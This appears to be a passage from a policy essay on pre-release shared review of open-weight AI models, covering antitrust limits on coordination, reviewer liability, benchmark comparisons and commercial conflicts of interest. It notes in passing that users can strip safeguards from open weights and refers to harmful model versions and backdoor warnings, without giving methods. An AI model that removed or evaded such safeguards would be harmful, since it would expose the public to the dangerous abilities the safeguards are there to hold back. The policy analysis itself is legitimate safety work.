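The developer most likely to refuse shared review may be Chinese, since Chinese laboratories publish most of the strongest open weights. Hedlin argues that the United States and China would find it easier to agree on safety standards if both had frontier open-weight models, because their commitments would then be comparable. If the United States had no such models, its proposal could look like an attempt to hold China back.

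Withholding weights can also delay defenders more than sophisticated attackers. A state agency may be able to steal the weights, copy a model by training on its answers, or buy access through intermediaries, while a volunteer who maintains a small program can't. In Commey's illustrative baseline, 61% of sophisticated attackers find a substitute within a year, compared with 50% of defenders. Casual attackers, however, have almost no other way to get the new ability, so a public release gives them nearly all of it.

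A review still helps if defenders use the time. Commey calculates the chance that a selected defender puts protection in place before the weights become public or attackers find a substitute. His baseline assumes the defender needs about five months on average. The table applies his formula to several waiting periods.

| Time before public release | Attackers need about 13 months to find a substitute | Attackers need about 3 months |
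|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9% | 8% |
| 3 months | 42% | 31% |
| 1 year | 70% | 38% |

A two-week wait achieves little in either column because most defenders haven't finished by then. With a longer wait, the attackers' speed matters much more. Commey made up the rates to illustrate the argument, and nobody has measured the real ones. He recommends tying the end of the wait to results, such as tested patches, instead of a date. Gold Eagle, a clearing house that the White House announced in July 2026, sorts flaws found with AI and passes them to defenders, but the announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone repairs them.

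Commey also compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing weights with removable safeguards was best in 44% of them, giving defenders early access in 31%, and keeping the model closed in 18%. These shares depend on the range of assumptions. Closed access was best in 8% of cases with a narrow range and 32% with a wide one, so the comparison doesn't show which policy is best in general.

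A second benefit of shared review is common evidence, and this benefit remains even if one developer refuses to take part. Z.ai reported a score of 24.4 for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, and CAISI measured 24%. Kimi K3 scored 32% on the same test and completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. Customers can compare these results across companies, which they can't do when each developer picks its own tests.

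Shared testing also removes a penalty for candour. Casper and colleagues observe that developers now have little incentive to be open about how they manage the risks of open weights. If only one company publishes an embarrassing result, it looks worse than competitors that tested nothing. If the same body tests everyone, a company can no longer protect itself by staying silent, and a refusal to take part becomes noticeable. Customers may not care, since many choose a model mainly on price and ability. Government buyers could make taking part matter more by requiring a review, and Hedlin wants agencies to favour secure American open-weight models when they buy.

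A shared rule achieves the least for a model that only matches those already public, so reviewers could save time by checking such models quickly and keeping the full six-week review for clearly stronger ones.

### Can competitors agree to wait?

In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that an agreement among laboratories to slow development until safety research catches up could count as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. It adds that existing statutory protections cover such an agreement only partly. An agreement to withhold weights until every participant's model passes a common test would face the same objection.

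*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even beneficial cooperation, including joint safety testing. According to Just Security, the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies directly about security, and small start-ups are least able to afford the legal advice. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on public sale, and Lawfare suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason. Reviewing a model before its weights are public requires access to unreleased models, which the two companies avoided.

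Current and former officials dispute that an antitrust exemption is necessary. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. The division's current head offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and smaller technology companies have also resisted the narrow waiver that Amodei requested.

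In 2014 the two antitrust agencies stated that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to cause problems. A warning about a backdoor in a model resembles this kind of information. But Mondaq points out that the statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. The Biden administration withdrew the agencies' general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and the agencies had not replaced them when AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* reviewed the question in 2026.

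Companies can therefore share evidence with fairly little legal risk, but promising to wait for each other, which would deal with a holdout, carries much more. A safer design would have each developer hire the same independent reviewer, receive only its own results, and decide separately, which would still produce common evidence. A law requiring review would go further, because each company would be obeying the government rather than a pact with its rivals, but it would reach only companies under that government's control.

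### Who answers for a mistaken approval?

If a review body approves a model and an attacker later uses it to shut down a hospital, the patients' families might sue the reviewer along with the developer. A volunteer committee couldn't pay the damages, and an insurer would charge a great deal to cover a risk that nobody knows how to price.

The reviewer's incentives are also lopsided, because people will blame it for a harmful model it approved, but few will notice a harmless one it rejected. A reviewer that fears lawsuits will tend to reject models, and one that depends on developers' fees will tend to approve them. If approval also protected the developer from lawsuits, developers would look for the most lenient reviewer. The Institute for Security and Technology treats liability for severe harm as the backstop of the proposal it examined, with no blanket protection for developers.

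The wording of a reviewer's task affects the reviewer's liability. Third Way, a Washington think tank, wants independent evaluators to say whether a model is safe to release. A reviewer who says yes gives something close to a guarantee. A reviewer who reports which tests it ran, what the model did and what remains untested promises much less, and could reasonably be held responsible only for carelessness or concealment. The developer would remain responsible for publishing the model. This would make reviewers easier to recruit, but politicians and customers would not get the clear verdict they want.

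Reviewers may also face lawsuits over their testing. According to a Stanford HAI policy brief, researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software have established legal protections, but those who test AI systems lack comparable ones. More than 350 researchers and advocates asked for such protection in March 2024. Testers who can download the weights avoid part of this problem, but a review before release still needs the developer's consent.

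### Test results that nobody should publish

Reporting which training examples make a model give dangerous help comes close to giving instructions, and OpenAI withheld the harmful version of gpt-oss for this reason. Software projects also keep some faults secret, but only until a patch is ready. A published model's dangerous ability cannot be patched, so reviewers may have to keep the finding secret for years.

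The American review scheme uses a classified benchmark, and this secrecy creates a weakness. According to a proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, the same authority sets the standard and checks models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. There are also no established criteria for selecting the scheme's "trusted partners". Under the proposal, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors.

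An open project could publish the scores, the general method, the reviewers' names and any dissent, and give the prompts, training examples and harmful weights only to a second team that repeats the tests. Outsiders would have to trust that the two teams were independent of each other, rather than trust the developer.

### A trade: legal protection for open weights

A Manhattan Institute proposal by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer (*New Policy Memo*) aims to settle some of these difficulties with a bargain. American laboratories want protection from antitrust claims so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation of their models. A laboratory that accepted this protection would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations.

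The public would gain a steady supply of American weights. American companies now release them voluntarily and irregularly, so users can't plan around new releases. Several hosts could offer the same model, and competition between them would push prices towards the cost of computing.

It is less clear whether the laboratories would gain, because the released models have to compete with Chinese ones. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, published in April 2026, a score of 151.6. To beat it that month, OpenAI would have had to release the weights of GPT-5.2, which scored 153.7 and was only four months old. GPT-5.1 scored lower than Kimi K2.6, at 149.7, though the margins of error on these scores are wide. gpt-oss, which OpenAI released voluntarily in August 2025, scored 140.8, below two Chinese open models already available. Gupta, Fuller and Speer concede that only a narrow range of models is strong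 enough to compete, safe enough to publish and harmless to the laboratories' intellectual property.

A laboratory that sells access to a model for four months before releasing its weights could complete even a three-month evaluation without delaying the release.

The value of the legal protection is also uncertain. If Kanter is right that the law already allows cooperation on security, the laboratories would be trading their weights for protection they mostly have. The trade is attractive only if their lawyers remain nervous. The Justice Department is reportedly considering an update to its guidance, and clearer guidance would reduce what laboratories were willing to give up.

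Shared review also needs a rule for what happens when a laboratory's scheduled model fails the risk evaluation. If the laboratory then loses its protection, everyone involved will want the evaluator to be lenient. If it keeps the protection, a laboratory that dislikes giving away its models gains from failing. Requiring the laboratory to publish a weaker model that does pass would remove most of the incentive to fail, though the weaker model might not compete with Kimi.

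The choice of evaluator therefore matters more here than in an ordinary review. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests a government body could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier laboratories, since private assessors would have to start from scratch. But the government would have a reason to be lenient, as with the prize Hedlin proposes. A research centre with fixed public funding and no part in promoting the releases would have less to gain from either verdict.

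Foreign developers do not need American antitrust protection, so the bargain would not stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a dangerous model. At most, it could reduce demand for the model.

### Who gains from strict rules, and who from lax ones

OpenAI and Anthropic both urged officials in July 2026 to scrutinise open models more closely, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Both companies sell access to closed models, so they stand to benefit. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, said this could lead to regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies they were supposed to restrain.

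A laboratory can sincerely hold safety concerns that also benefit it commercially. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quotes Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, who thinks many of the laboratories' safety concerns are genuine but doesn't want them to form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke of King's College London finds the timing of the laboratories' calls to slow down suspicious, because cheaper Chinese models were undercutting them. Neither observation is evidence against the technical claim, which UK AISI also makes, that users can strip safeguards from open weights.

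Opponents of restrictions have as much at stake as supporters. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the July letter against restrictions, argues that closed models aren't inherently safe because attackers can breach them. AI News names IBM and Dell, as well as Nvidia, as companies with a commercial interest in open models. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* also raises the concern that compulsory review would favour large companies. That is a fair objection to a long review, but it supports a quick, publicly funded review at least as well as it supports having no review.

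Some companies have interests on both sides. AI Central's *Cui Bono* reports that OpenAI signed the letter within days of its publication, although it had urged scrutiny of open models the same month. Microsoft, which owns about 27% of OpenAI, was among the letter's leaders, and its cloud business can earn money from both open and closed models.

Commey's model explains why developers may publish models that harm society overall and withhold models that would benefit it. A company counts all of its own profit but only the share of the harm it expects to pay for. Suppose publishing a model earns its developer $50 million, brings other people $200 million in benefits and causes $400 million in expected harm, of which the developer would pay 5%. Society loses $150 million, but the developer gains $30 million and publishes. Now suppose publishing a safer model would cost a closed laboratory $60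 million in subscriptions, bring others $200 million in benefits and cause $20 million in harm, of which the laboratory would again pay 5%. Society would gain $120 million, but the laboratory would lose $61 million, so it keeps the model closed. Making developers pay for more of the harm would correct the first decision but not the second, which needs a payment or a bargain like the Manhattan Institute's.
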